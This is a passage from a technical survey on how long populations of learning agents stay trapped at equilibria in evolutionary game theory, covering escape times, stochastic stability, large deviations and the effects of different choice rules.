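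Memory loss has a larger effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (Galla, 2011). The players choose between always cooperating, always defecting and tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Always defecting is the only strict equilibrium. With little memory loss, the players learn to defect. With somewhat more, defection and a cycle that includes cooperation are both attractors. With more still, the cycle shrinks to a stable mixture, mostly of cooperation and tit-for-tat. Because these states attract the deterministic learning process, the time to escape from them should grow exponentially with the batch size, but Galla does not measure it.

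*Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues, 2011) measures escape times, starting with two players of Hawk-Dove. In its version of the game, Hawk's advantage is ½ − y when the opponent plays Hawk with probability y. Near the even split, the difference between the two players' probabilities of playing Hawk grows at a rate of β/4 − λ per update, so the split is unstable if λ < β/4 and stable if λ > β/4. This is the same slope condition as in the two-population game, because the logit response at rationality β/λ has a slope of β/(4λ) at the even split.

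Let a be the size of the growth or decay rate, σ²/M the variance of the noise added per update, and R the distance at which the players count as having escaped. Write z = MaR²/σ². For large M, the mean escape time in updates is

unstable: (1/2a) × (ln z + 1.96),

neutral: MR²/σ²,

stable: (1/2a) × √(π/z) × e^z.

At β = 0.1 and R = 0.1, the formulas give these times:

| Batch size M | Unstable, λ = 0 | Neutral, λ = 0.025 | Stable, λ = 0.05 |
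|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81 | 320 | 37,000 |
| 10 | 95 | 640 | 79 million |
| 20 | 109 | 1,280 | 490 trillion |

Doubling the batch size M adds about 14 updates to the escape time in the unstable case, doubles it in the neutral case and roughly squares its exponential factor in the stable case. Each update takes M rounds, so escape times measured in rounds have an extra factor of M. The derivation and the plotted simulations show that the escape time from the stable state grows faster than M, although Galla's 2009 paper and a passage in Realpe-Gomez and colleagues both describe it as growing more slowly.

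Realpe-Gomez and colleagues find the same order of regimes in rock-paper-scissors. A power-law fit at the neutral point gives an exponent of 0.98, close to the predicted 1. In a game among ten players on a network, the fitted exponent is about 1.3, and they attribute the gap to approximations in the theory.

They also find that learners in these games settle on pure strategies only if the deterministic learning process does, whereas a finite population of imitators always fixates eventually. With λ above β/4, the Hawk-Dove players fluctuate around the even split and never settle on a pure strategy.

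### How much depends on the rule

The objection that these traps are artefacts of peculiar learning rules has some force for cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. An agent who knows the payoffs, observes a few opponents and chooses the best reply to what they did will always defect, because defection is the best reply to any sample. Among agents who learn by testing, cooperation depends on having few trials, since for fixed g and l defection becomes globally stable once k is large enough. Logit choice and forgetful learning also produce some cooperation, but the amount falls as β or β/λ rises.

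The mixed trap in two-population Hawk-Dove requires much weaker conditions on the learning rule. A rule can produce the trap if the probability of choosing Hawk depends only on the other population's state and, near the rest point, changes by less than one percentage point for each point of change in that state. Small samples, high noise and short memory can all make the response this weak. A rule close to the exact best reply responds too steeply to produce the trap.

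The trap in the Exit game depends on its payoffs. The agents already follow the best reply almost exactly, and following it more closely would not let them escape. In a coordination game, the same agents would settle near a strict equilibrium. This is consistent with Arieli and Young's result, which establishes only that the wait can be exponential in weakly acyclic games.

All of these traps rely on chance deviations averaging out in a large population or a large batch. A common shock does not average out, so it could also end the cooperation among agents who try each action twice. If a rumor made cooperation look worse to everyone for five units of time, cooperation would fall from 28 percent to about 0.2 percent in a population of any size.

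## Escape when noise vanishes and the population is fixed

Most of the traps described so far last because a large population averages out its members' mistakes. A small population can stay in a trap just as long if its members rarely make mistakes. Economists usually study this case by fixing the population size N, letting the noise go to zero, and asking how fast the escape time grows.

### The price of a mistake

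Let P(x, y) be the probability that one revision takes the population from state x to a neighboring state y. The cost of this step is

c(x, y) = −lim (1/β) ln P(x, y) as β → ∞,

so for large β the probability is roughly e^(−βc). Switching to a best reply costs nothing. Under logit choice, a mistake that lowers the agent's payoff by d costs d. Under best response with mutations, every mistake costs 1 if ε is the probability of the wrong choice and ε = e^(−β). The chance that a suitable agent gets to revise doesn't depend on β, so it adds nothing to the cost.

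A step whose probability is of order e^(−βc) has resistance c. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the resistance of a path is the sum of their resistances. Let C be the lowest resistance of any path out of a trap. After a failed attempt, best replies soon bring the population back, and the next attempt starts afresh. Each attempt succeeds with a probability of order e^(−βC), so the mean escape time grows like e^(βC).

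Take ten agents in the running game under logit choice. To pass the one-third threshold, the population must get from zero to four A players. The four mistakes cost 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and C is 2.2. The exact sum for birth-death chains gives these mean waits:

| β | Exact wait, in revisions | e^(2.2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,600 | 60,000 |
| 10 | 82 million | 3.6 billion |
| 20 | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |

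Between β = 10 and β = 20, the logarithm of the exact wait grows by 2.16 per unit of β, close to the predicted 2.2. The exponential alone overstates the wait by a factor of 23 at β = 5 and 64 at β = 20.

### What holds a population without noise

If agents switch only to best replies, the population follows the zero-noise dynamics. Unlike the mean dynamic, these allow every sequence of best replies that has positive probability, however unlikely. A recurrent class is a set of states that the zero-noise dynamics cannot leave and in which every state can be reached from every other. In the running game, all-A and all-B are each a recurrent class, and every other state can reach at least one of them.

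A recurrent class can also be a cluster of states around a mixed equilibrium. Suppose 101 agents play Hawk-Dove and choose best replies. With 50 Hawks, each Dove faces 50 Hawks and 50 Doves and is indifferent, so it may switch. With 51 Hawks, each Hawk faces the same mix and is also indifferent. The population can move freely between these two states but cannot leave them without a mistake. Going from 51 Hawks to 75 takes 24 mistakes, so the wait grows like ε^(−24) under best response with mutations. Under logit choice, the payoff losses from these mistakes add up to 6, so the wait grows like e^(6β).

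The Exit game from the previous section has a recurrent class in which the population keeps moving. If nobody plays Exit, Rock stops being a best reply before its share passes three-quarters, but Exit becomes a best reply only if at least four-fifths of the population plays Rock. Best-replying agents therefore keep switching among Rock, Paper and Scissors forever. To escape, at least about a twentieth of the population must make mistakes.

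The method treats all these cases alike because it depends only on how hard it is to leave a recurrent class, whether or not the class is a strict equilibrium.

### The same trap under three choice rules

In the running game, leaving all-B requires about N/3 mistakes and leaving all-A about 2N/3. The cost of these mistakes depends on the choice rule. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) describes a rule by a function that gives the cost of a mistake for each payoff loss d. Best response with mutations, logit choice and probit choice all fit this description. In probit choice, agents observe each payoff with an independent, normally distributed error of variance η and pick the strategy that looks better.

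| Rule | Cost of a mistake | Leaving all-B | Leaving all-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response with mutations | 1 | N/3 | 2N/3 |
| Logit | d | N/6 | 2N/3 |
| Probit | d²/4 | N/36 | 2N/9 |

These are the leading terms for large N. For logit choice with N divisible by three, the exact costs are N/6 + ½ and 2N/3 + 1.

On the way out of all-B, the payoff loss falls steadily from 1 to 0 as more agents play A. It averages 1/2, so the logit cost is half the number of mistakes. On the way out of all-A, the loss falls from 2 to 0 and averages 1, so the logit cost equals the number of mistakes. This equality depends on the units of payoff, since doubling all payoffs would double the logit costs, quadruple the probit costs and leave the mutation costs unchanged.

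The ratio between the two escape-time exponents doesn't depend on the units. The exponent for leaving all-A is twice the exponent for leaving all-B under mutations, four times under logit choice and eight times under probit choice. The more strongly a rule discourages mistakes that lose a lot of payoff, the harder it makes leaving the equilibrium where mistakes lose more. In *Exit from Equilibrium in Coordination Games under Probit Choice*, Arigapudi finds the most likely exit paths for a class of three-strategy games when the population also grows.

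When there are two recurrent classes, their escape costs determine where the population spends its time in the long run. If C_A and C_B are the costs of leaving all-A and all-B, the ratio of time near all-A to time near all-B grows like e^(β(C_A − C_B)). All-A is therefore stochastically stable under all three rules.

That agreement breaks down if the mistake rate can differ between states. Suppose agents err with probability ε when B is the best reply but with the larger probability ε^(1/3) when A is. The probability of leaving all-A is then of order ε^(2N/9), larger than the ε^(N/3) for leaving all-B, so all-B becomes stochastically stable. *Epsilon-stability and the speed of learning in network games* (Azomahou and Opolot, 2014) attributes to Bergin and Lipman (1996) the general result that a suitable pattern of mistake rates can make any outcome stable in the long run.

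### Agents who care about risk

Even with the payoffs and mistake rates fixed, escape costs change if agents care about risk. Mohammadi and colleagues let each agent value a strategy by

(1/r) ln E[exp(r × payoff)],

where the expectation is over the random opponent. As r goes to zero, this becomes the average payoff. With a positive r agents give extra weight to lucky matches, and with a negative r to unlucky ones. (The paper writes β for this parameter, which has nothing to do with rationality.)

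In the running game, their formula for the share of A players at which the two strategies tie simplifies to 1/(2 + eʳ). For 100 agents, the cost of leaving all-B changes as follows:

| Risk parameter r | Threshold | Mistakes needed | Logit cost per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (risk-averse) | 0.42 | 43 | 0.208 |
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 0.33 | 34 | 0.167 |
| 1 (risk-seeking) | 0.21 | 22 | 0.094 |

Risk-seeking agents leave all-B sooner because they overweight the chance of meeting another A player and getting a payoff of 2. But the threshold stays below one half for every r, so all-A is stochastically stable in a large population. Mohammadi and colleagues prove this for any equilibrium whose strategy pays at least as much as the other strategy, both when agents coordinate and when they mismatch, and strictly more in one of these cases.

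When the two advantages belong to different equilibria, risk attitudes can change the outcome. In one of the paper's games, two players get 4 each if both use the first strategy and 3 each if both use the second. If they choose differently, the player using the first strategy gets 0 and the other gets 2. Risk-neutral agents prefer the first strategy only if more than 60 percent of the population plays it, so under best response with mutations the safer second strategy wins in the long run. The threshold falls to one half at r ≈ 0.28, and for larger r the first strategy wins.

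Their simulations show which basin two populations fall into from an even split, but do not test escape from it. Each run puts two populations of 100 in a similar game for 1,500 revisions. The first population ends up at its preferred equilibrium more often as it becomes more risk-seeking, and the switch comes near the point where the two escape costs are equal. But at the chosen noise level an agent errs only once in about 22,000 revisions, so most runs contain no mistakes that could cause an escape.

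### Resting places on the way

With more than two recurrent classes, the population may stop at intermediate classes before reaching a given one. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability*, shows that these stops make the transition faster.

The basin of a recurrent class is the set of states from which the zero-noise dynamics are certain to reach it. The class's radius is the lowest resistance of any path out of this basin. Its coradius is the highest resistance among the least-resistance paths into the class from each of the other states. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the class contains all the stochastically stable states, and the expected wait to reach it is at most of order ε^(−coradius). In the running game under mutations, all-A has a radius of about 2N/3 and a coradius of about N/3, so the expected wait to reach it is at most of order ε^(−N/3).

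The coradius bound can greatly overstate the wait. Suppose there are three conventions, X, Y and Z, each a recurrent class. Moving from X to Y takes two mistakes, as does moving from Y to Z, and each move back takes three. The coradius of Z is 4 because the path from X takes four mistakes in total, so at ε = 0.01 the bound is of order 100 million periods.

Four mistakes in quick succession are not necessary, however. After two mistakes the population is at Y, where it stays until the next two come along. If each move has a probability per period of exactly ε raised to its number of mistakes, the mean wait from X to Z is

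(2 + ε)/ε²,

which is 20,100 periods at ε = 0.01.

The modified coradius accounts for these stops by subtracting the radius of each intermediate recurrent class from the cost of the path. Y has a radius of 2, so the modified cost from X to Z is 4 − 2 = 2, and the bound on the wait drops to order ε⁻². The modified coradius can also replace the coradius in the test for stochastic stability. Z has a radius of 3, which is greater than the modified coradius of 2 but less than the coradius of 4, so only the modified test shows that the population spends most of its time there.

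Small obstacles to switching can create such resting places. Suppose 100 agents play the running game under best response with mutations, but switch deliberately only if they gain more than 0.3. With 24 to 43 A players, neither strategy is better by more than 0.3, so each of these 20 states is a resting place. To reach all-A from all-B, the population needs 44 mistakes instead of 34, but once 24 agents play A, the remaining mistakes can come one at a time. Each of the 20 resting places has a radius of 1, so the modified cost is 44 − 20 = 24. This reluctance to switch therefore shortens the wait from order ε^(−34) to order ε^(−24).

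Levin and Loch-Temzelides (2025), in *Symbiosis emergence and abandonment in nature*, apply the idea to plants that trade carbon for nutrients with soil fungi. In their model, the partnership is beneficial only if enough plants take part. Over a range of participation levels, plants with and without fungal partners do equally well, so every state in this range is a rest point. Transitions between full partnership and none are far more likely to pass through these intermediate states than to happen directly. This fits a reconstruction of the evolutionary history of about 3,000 seed plant species, in which direct transitions are rare.

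### Comparing more than two traps

The radius tests are sufficient for stochastic stability but not necessary. A method from Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* always gives an answer. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) sets out its definitions. The method uses trees that connect the recurrent classes. In each tree, one class is the root, and every other class has one arrow to another class, so that following the arrows always leads to the root. The cost of a tree is the sum of the costs of the moves its arrows represent. The root of the lowest-cost tree is stochastically stable.

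Change two costs in the three-convention example, so that moving from X to Y takes four mistakes and moving from Y to Z takes one. Moving back still takes three mistakes at each stage. The cheapest trees are:

| Root | Arrows | Cost | Long-run share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Z → Y, Y → X | 3 + 3 = 6 | of order ε |
| Y | X → Y, Z → Y | 4 + 3 = 7 | of order ε² |
| Z | X → Y, Y → Z | 4 + 1 = 5 | close to 1 |

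Z is stochastically stable even though X is harder to leave. At ε = 0.01, a stay at X lasts about 100 million periods and a stay at Z about a million, yet the population spends about 99 percent of its time at Z. This is because the population moves from Y to Z 10,000 times as often as from Y back to X, so stays at X are very rare. Neither radius test settles this example, because Z's radius of 3 is smaller than its modified coradius of 4.

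*Waiting times and equilibrium selection* (Beggs, 2005) uses similar diagrams to find the order of the waiting time. The exponent for the wait to get from X to Z is the cost of the lowest-cost tree rooted at Z, minus the cost of the lowest-cost diagram that has one arrow fewer and no longer leads from X to Z. In the example, this diagram contains only the arrow from Y to Z, so the exponent is 5 − 1 = 4. The modified coradius is also 4 here, but in general it is only an upper bound on the exponent.

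### Learners who test their beliefs

Trees become simple when the resistance of a move depends only on where it starts. This is true of a learning rule that Yang and Wu introduced, which *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) extends to games played over time.

Each player has a belief about how the others play and responds to it with a slightly noisy best reply. Strategies stay fixed for a long stretch of rounds, called an epoch, after which each player may test its belief against what it observed. A player whose belief fails the test draws a new one at random. A player whose belief passes still draws a new one with probability ξ^(f(V)) and otherwise keeps it, where ξ is the noise that goes to zero and V is the payoff the player expects. The function f is increasing, so players who expect higher payoffs explore less.

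Without noise, the population stays in a state exactly when every player's belief is close to the truth. These states are the recurrent classes, and the players' strategies in them form approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating. These equilibria need not be strict or even pure.

The process leaves such a state only if a player explores. That player can draw a wrong belief that makes it behave in a way the others don't expect. All the players' beliefs are then inaccurate, and error-free tests reject them, so everyone can draw new beliefs and reach any other recurrent class without further resistance. The least resistance to escape is therefore the lowest value of f(V) among the players. A tree's resistance is the sum of the escape resistances of every class except its root, so the tree with the least resistance is rooted at the class with the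 highest escape resistance. The rule therefore selects the approximate equilibrium in which the worst-off player, measured by f(V), does best.

In one of Yang and Wu's examples, two players choose between Stag and Hare. Each gets 4 if both choose Stag, and a player who chooses Hare always gets 3. With f(V) = V, the resistance to leaving the Stag equilibrium is about 4, while the resistance to leaving the Hare equilibrium or the mixed one is about 3, so Stag is selected. In a population using best response with mutations, Hare would be selected, because Stag is a best reply only if at least three-quarters of the population plays it. The function f can also favor one player. In a game where the players want to meet but prefer different places, subtracting 0.1 from one player's f makes that player explore more, and the rule selects that player's preferred equilibrium.

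Wang and Wu apply the rule to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. The firms can keep output low and profits high if each responds to a deviation by producing the competitive amount for several rounds. Competitive production in every round is also an equilibrium, but its lowest profit is smaller, which makes it easier to leave. If the firms are patient, remember enough past rounds and observe output accurately, suitable learning parameters make every stochastically stable state collusive, meaning that even the firm with the lowest profit earns more than the lowest competitive profit. With identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to the highest level that equal output allows.

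The paper bounds the number of rounds a reliable test needs, which grows only like ln(1/ξ), but not the number of epochs before the firms reach a collusive state. The escape costs give a partial estimate of that time, since leaving a state with escape cost c takes on the order of ξ^(−c) epochs. At ξ = 0.01 in the Stag game, that is a million epochs for Hare and 100 million for Stag.

The missing factor could be enormous. Suppose two players, each with two actions, remember the last three rounds, which gives 85 possible histories. If beliefs come in steps of one percentage point, each player has more than 10¹⁷⁰ possible beliefs. Players who draw new beliefs at random could take a very long time to find accurate ones.

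### When the limit is too far away

The standard objection is that the vanishing-noise limit describes a future too distant to matter. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) credits Ellison with noting in 1993 that switches between equilibria can take incredibly long. In the running example, with 100 agents who choose wrongly 1 percent of the time, the population takes about 10⁴² revisions to leave all-B.

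The exponential alone would give ε^(−34), or 10⁶⁸ revisions. Most of the difference comes from the number of ways to choose which 34 agents switch, about 6 × 10²⁶. If m is the smallest number of A players above the threshold, and the threshold itself is not a possible state, the limiting formula with its prefactor is

mean wait ≈ N / (m × number of ways to choose m agents out of N) × e^(βC).

For a fixed population, the prefactor doesn't depend on β, so it drops out of the limit. But it shrinks exponentially as N grows, so omitting it makes the estimate worse in larger populations.

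Under logit choice, even the formula with its prefactor is accurate only when β is very large. With 33 A players among 100 agents, choosing A lowers the payoff by only 0.01, so a revising agent is almost equally likely to choose either strategy unless β is well above 100. At such values of β, the wait exceeds 10⁷⁰⁰ revisions. At β = 5, the exact wait calculated earlier is about 2 × 10¹³ revisions, whereas e^(βC) is about 2 × 10³⁷.

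Azomahou and Opolot respond by keeping the noise positive. They call an outcome epsilon-stable if it has the highest long-run probability at the given mistake rates, regardless of what would happen as the noise vanished. Their example has three players and two conventions, of which all-A is stochastically stable in the usual sense. At ε = 0.01, they set the rate of mistakes leading away from all-B far below the rate of those leading away from all-A, and the population spends 71 percent of its time at all-B. With the same relative rates, all-A would become more likely than all-B only if ε fell below about 0.006.

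They report mixing times of more than 10⁸ periods for this case and 10¹⁵ for a similar one with ε = 0.0001. Their transition probabilities imply shorter times of about a million and a trillion periods, respectively, to come within a distance of 1/4 of the stationary distribution. These times are still long for three players, but mainly because one kind of mistake is rare. If the players at ε = 0.01 were equally likely to pick either action by mistake, they would leave all-B after about 67 periods.

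Epsilon-stability does not assume vanishing noise, but it still describes the stationary distribution, which a population may take very long to reach. Azomahou and Opolot therefore also derive a lower bound on the expected time in a basin at positive noise. The bound depends on both the number of mistakes needed to escape and how likely those mistakes are, so the population need not stay longest in the largest basin. For example, five mistakes with probability 0.3 each have a joint probability of about 1 in 400, compared with one in a million for two mistakes with probability 0.001 each.

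## Escape when the population grows and noise is fixed

With three or more strategies, the growth rate of the escape time depends on the most likely route out of the basin. Large deviations theory assigns each path a score for how unlikely its departures from the mean dynamic are, and the most likely route out is the one with the lowest score. Freidlin and Wentzell developed the theory for continuous systems with small random disturbances, and Sandholm and Staudigl adapt it to population games.

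### The cost of moving against the drift

In a short time dt there are N dt revisions. With three strategies, each revision has seven possible outcomes, namely six kinds of switch and no change. Let ν(z) be the probability of outcome z at the current state. In a large population the outcomes usually occur in nearly these proportions, and the state follows the mean dynamic. To move differently, the population needs the outcomes to occur in other proportions λ. The probability of this is roughly exp(−N dt × R), where

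R = Σ λ(z) ln(λ(z)/ν(z))

is the relative entropy of λ with respect to ν. It is zero only if λ equals ν. The cost of a velocity v at state x, written L(x, v), is the smallest R among all proportions that produce v on average. Only the smallest counts, because every other way of producing v is exponentially less likely.

Take the running game under logit choice with β = 5, at a state where 10 percent play A. A revision adds an A player with probability 0.026 and removes one with probability 0.097, so the mean dynamic lowers x at a rate of 0.071. Moving against this drift has the following costs per agent:

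| Upward speed | Cost per unit of time | Cost per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standing still) | 0.022 | – |
| 0.035 | 0.052 | 1.46 |
| 0.071 | 0.092 | 1.30 |
| 0.141 | 0.204 | 1.44 |

A slow climb is unlikely because the population must move against the drift for longer, and a fast one because it needs a more unusual run of revisions. The most likely climb moves at exactly the speed of the drift, in the opposite direction. The two probabilities then trade places, so revisions add an A player with frequency q and remove one with frequency p. The negative log-probability of the climb grows by (q − p) ln(q/p) per unit of time. Dividing by the speed q − p gives ln(q/p), the slope of the landscape S from the two-strategy case.

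The most likely escape therefore follows the path of the mean dynamic in reverse. At β = 5, the climb from 5 to 25 percent A takes about three units of time, but the average wait for an escape in a population of 100 is 184 billion units because successful attempts are rare.

### From path costs to escape times

The cost of a path is the sum of its running costs, ∫ L(x, dx/dt) dt. For a path of fixed duration, Sandholm and Staudigl prove that the probability of staying close to it falls like e^(−N × cost). Let C be the lowest cost of any path from an attractor to the edge of a region around it that lies inside its basin. Then, as N grows,

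(1/N) × ln(escape time) → C.

This holds both for the mean escape time and, with probability approaching one, for the escape time of a single run.

The argument bounds the escape time above and below. For any small ε and large enough N, a population anywhere in the region reaches the edge within some fixed time T with probability at least e^(−N(C + ε)), so the mean escape time is at most T e^(N(C + ε)). Conversely, each attempt to escape lasts at least some fixed time and succeeds with probability below e^(−N(C − ε)), so escape before time e^(N(C − 2ε)) becomes exponentially unlikely as N grows. Sandholm and Staudigl only sketch this second stage, since the full proof requires adapting arguments for continuous processes to ever finer grids.

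The theorem requires every strategy to have a positive probability of being chosen at every revision, which rules out pure imitation. It also requires the switching probabilities to be continuous, which rules out best response with mutations.

The costs depend on more than the mean dynamic. Sandholm's *Revision Protocols, Orders of Limits, and Stochastic Stability* compares two imitation rules in a coordination game. The strategy Safe always has a payoff of 2, and Risky has a payoff of 1 + 2x when a share x of agents plays it. Under imitation of success, an agent copies another with probability proportional to the other's payoff. Under imitation driven by dissatisfaction, the probability of copying is proportional to 4 minus the agent's own payoff. One agent per strategy never switches, so there is always someone to copy for each strategy.

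The two rules have the same mean dynamic, with the boundary between the basins at x = 1/2, but their climbs per agent differ:

| Rule | Leaving all-Safe | Leaving all-Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of success | 0.153 | 0.108 |
| Imitation driven by dissatisfaction | 0.108 | 0.153 |

A large population thus spends most of its time at all-Safe under imitation of success and at all-Risky, which pays more, under the other rule. The mean dynamic depends on the difference between the probabilities of a step up and a step down, while how fast escape times grow with the population depends on their ratio. Near all-Safe, an agent who meets a user of the other strategy is twice as likely to switch to Safe as to Risky under imitation of success, and one and a half times as likely under the other rule. Near all-Risky, such an agent is one and a half times as likely to switch to Risky as to Safe under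 imitation of success, and twice as likely under the other rule.

### The Hamilton–Jacobi equation

An equation for the landscape can replace the search over paths. Suppose the stationary weight of state x is about e^(−NS(x)). The population reaches x through a revision with outcome z from the state x − z/N, so

μ(x) = Σ μ(x − z/N) ν(z), summing over all outcomes z.

The weight of x − z/N is about μ(x) × exp(z·∇S), where ∇S is the slope of S in each direction. The small change in ν between neighboring states does not matter at this level of precision. Dividing by μ(x) gives the Hamilton–Jacobi equation:

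Σ ν(z) exp(z·∇S) = 1.

With two strategies it becomes

p e^(S′) + q e^(−S′) + (1 − p − q) = 1,

which factors into (e^(S′) − 1)(p − q e^(−S′)) = 0. One solution is a flat landscape, S′ = 0. The other is S′ = ln(q/p), as before.

With three strategies, the state can move in two independent directions, so there are two unknown slopes but still only one equation. At each state, a curve of slope pairs satisfies this equation. The correct pairs must also be the slopes of a single function across all states.

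Logit choice shows why this is difficult. At each state, one solution comes from balancing every kind of switch against its reverse. Moving agents from strategy i to strategy j then raises the landscape at the rate

ln(xⱼ/xᵢ) − β(πⱼ − πᵢ).

In most games, however, these changes don't add up to zero around a closed loop of states, so no landscape has these slopes everywhere. Potential games do have such a landscape. Sandholm and Staudigl expect no explicit solution outside potential games with logit choice and games with two strategies. In other cases, one has to compute S numerically, and it can have creases where two different routes to the same state are equally difficult.

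### Two limits in the running game

The small-noise cost of leaving all-B in the running game is N/6 for large N. At β = 5, this suggests that the escape time grows like e^(0.833N). The true rate at this noise level is 0.227 per agent. Four contributions account for the difference:

| Contribution | Per agent |
|---|---|
| Payoff losses, times β, on the way from all-B to one-third A | 0.8333 |
| Number of ways to choose which third of the agents play A | −0.6365 |
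| The peak lies at 26.6 percent A, before the one-third threshold | +0.0233 |
| The valley lies at 0.75 percent A, slightly below all-B | +0.0071 |
| Total | 0.2272 |

The second contribution, the entropy, accounts for most of the gap. It is part of the prefactor when only β grows, but part of the exponent when N grows.

The two calculations still agree if the remaining parameter also goes to its limit. As β grows, the entropy becomes negligible next to the payoff losses, and the climb divided by β approaches 1/6:

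| β | Climb per agent, divided by β |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.104 |
| 20 | 0.135 |
| 50 | 0.154 |
| 100 | 0.160 |
| Limit | 0.167 |

The small-noise value becomes accurate slowly as β increases. At β = 50 it is still 8 percent too high, and the exponential factor for 100 agents is already about e⁷⁷⁰.

Sandholm proves a general version of this result for two-strategy games. Under best response with mutations, logit, probit and similar rules, the stationary weights fall at the same rate per agent and per unit of β whether the large-population limit or the small-noise limit is taken first. Both orders therefore select the same long-run equilibrium, unless there is a tie, which neither order resolves.

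### When the order changes the answer

Imitation with rare mutations behaves differently. Binmore, Samuelson and Vaughan studied such models in 1995, and Sandholm bases a Hawk-Dove example on later work by Binmore and Samuelson. In this example, two agents playing the same strategy get 1 each. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 3 and the Dove gets 2. The mixed equilibrium has two-thirds Hawks. Agents copy others with probability proportional to the others' payoffs, and also switch to each strategy at a small mutation rate ε.

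If N goes to infinity before ε goes to zero, all the long-run weight ends up at the mixed equilibrium. In the opposite order, it ends up at all-Hawk. To leave all-Hawk, the population needs a single mutation, which takes a time of order 1/ε. To reach all-Hawk from the mixture, it has to cross a barrier of 0.109 per agent, which takes a time of order e^(0.109N). The weight goes to the state where the population stays longer, and that depends on which limit is taken first.

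For 100 agents, Sandholm finds that all-Hawk has 4.6 percent of the long-run weight at ε = 10⁻⁵ and 83 percent at ε = 10⁻⁷. The same formulas give all-Hawk half the long-run weight at about ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷ for 100 agents and about 6 × 10⁻¹² for 200. Sandholm therefore considers the large-population limit more relevant in economics, where mistakes are not so rare, but sees no clear choice in biology, where mutation rates can be very small.

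The disagreement depends on the population being able to lose a strategy completely. Sandholm shows that adding one committed agent for each strategy makes the two orders agree, even though these two agents are a negligible share of a large population.

### The cheapest way out with three strategies

To get explicit results with three strategies, Sandholm and Staudigl take the noise to zero first and then let the population grow. Under logit choice, the cost of a path in this double limit is again the total payoff lost through mistakes, now with each mistake weighted by the share of agents who make it. This cost no longer depends on the speed of the path or the order in which agents revise.

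Finding the lowest-cost escape is then an optimal control problem, where one chooses a direction of motion at every state to minimize the total cost. Sandholm and Staudigl prove that the lowest-cost paths in finite populations, with costs divided by N, converge to its solution. With logit choice, they solve the problem by proposing a cost for every starting state and checking that no direction of motion gives a lower one. The cost is linear in each kind of switch, so at each state they only have to check the six directions in which agents switch from one strategy to another.

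Their solution covers coordination games that have an equilibrium with all three strategies in use and satisfy the marginal bandwagon property, which means that an agent who switches to a strategy raises that strategy's payoff relative to every other strategy. The most likely escape from a convention then involves only mistakes toward one other strategy. The population moves along an edge of the triangle of states, with the third strategy unused, and leaves the basin at the mixed equilibrium on that edge. Mistakes toward the third strategy would also make the escape less likely, but they would do less to make the second strategy attractive.

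Suppose everyone plays i, and an agent who switches to j loses d. As more agents switch, this loss falls at a constant rate s and reaches zero when a share d/s plays j. The average loss on the way is d/2, so the cost per agent is

d²/(2s).

In the running game, leaving all-B has d = 1 and s = 3, which gives the familiar 1/6.

One of their examples has these payoffs to the row strategy, with q between 0 and 5:

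| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Strategy 2 | 2 − q | 6 | 0 |
| Strategy 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The barrier to leaving all-1 is (5 + q)²/(2(11 + q)) toward strategy 2 and 1.25 toward strategy 3. At q = 0.6, the barrier toward strategy 2 is 1.35, so the population leaves toward strategy 3. Under best response with mutations, the exit direction depends on the share of agents who have to err. This share is 48 percent toward strategy 2 and 50 percent toward strategy 3, so the same population would leave toward strategy 2.

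The choice rule also affects which convention prevails in the long run. Under logit choice, all-2 is stochastically stable until q reaches 3.4, and all-1 is stochastically stable beyond that. Under mutations, the cost formulas place this change at q = 1. Between q = 1 and q = 3.4, a smaller fraction of agents has to leave all-2 than all-1 before the convention breaks down, but the agents who leave all-2 give up more payoff by doing so.

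Reaching a particular convention can require a less direct route than escaping the current one. In games without a potential, the most likely path from one convention to another may first follow the edge toward the third strategy, turn into the interior at the mixed equilibrium on that edge, and continue to the state where all three strategies have equal payoffs. In the example above, the most likely path always follows the direct edge. Under mutations, the most likely path between conventions in this class of games never has to pass through the interior.

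These paths describe agents whose choices have very little noise. At a fixed noise level, a large population is unlikely to stay on an edge, where nobody plays the third strategy. If a revising agent picks that strategy with probability σ, the chance that nobody picks it for one unit of time is (1 − σ)^N, which decays exponentially in N at rate −ln(1 − σ). The likeliest escape therefore runs through states where a few agents play the third strategy. Sandholm and Staudigl expect that the likeliest paths will usually agree with the small-noise ones if the noise goes to zero after the population has grown. The survey *Large deviations and stochastic stability in population games* covers both orders of limits, but its treatment of this one includes conjectures and open problems.

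### More strategies

The control problem gets harder to solve with each added strategy. In *Positive feedback in coordination games*, Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2021) compare paths directly instead of solving it. They take any escape path under logit choice and rearrange its steps to get a more likely one.

If the game has the marginal bandwagon property, an escape path is more likely when agents abandon the current convention before they abandon any other strategy, and when they make all mistakes of one kind in a row instead of alternating between kinds. In a finite population, the most likely path may still contain several such runs, and Hwang and Rey-Bellet cite an earlier example with two kinds of mistakes. In the large-population limit, under some regularity conditions, the most likely path contains only one kind of mistake, however many strategies the game has. The result holds for one-population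 and two-population models.

The search over all paths thus reduces to comparing one number for each alternative strategy. Suppose there are ten conventions, numbered 1 to 10, and agents who match on a convention get a payoff equal to its number, while those who don't match get 0. The formula d²/(2s) gives 0.83 for leaving convention 5 toward convention 10, and 1.14 for leaving it toward convention 6. The population most likely leaves through repeated mistakes toward the convention with the highest payoff, even though the first mistake loses 5 in either case.

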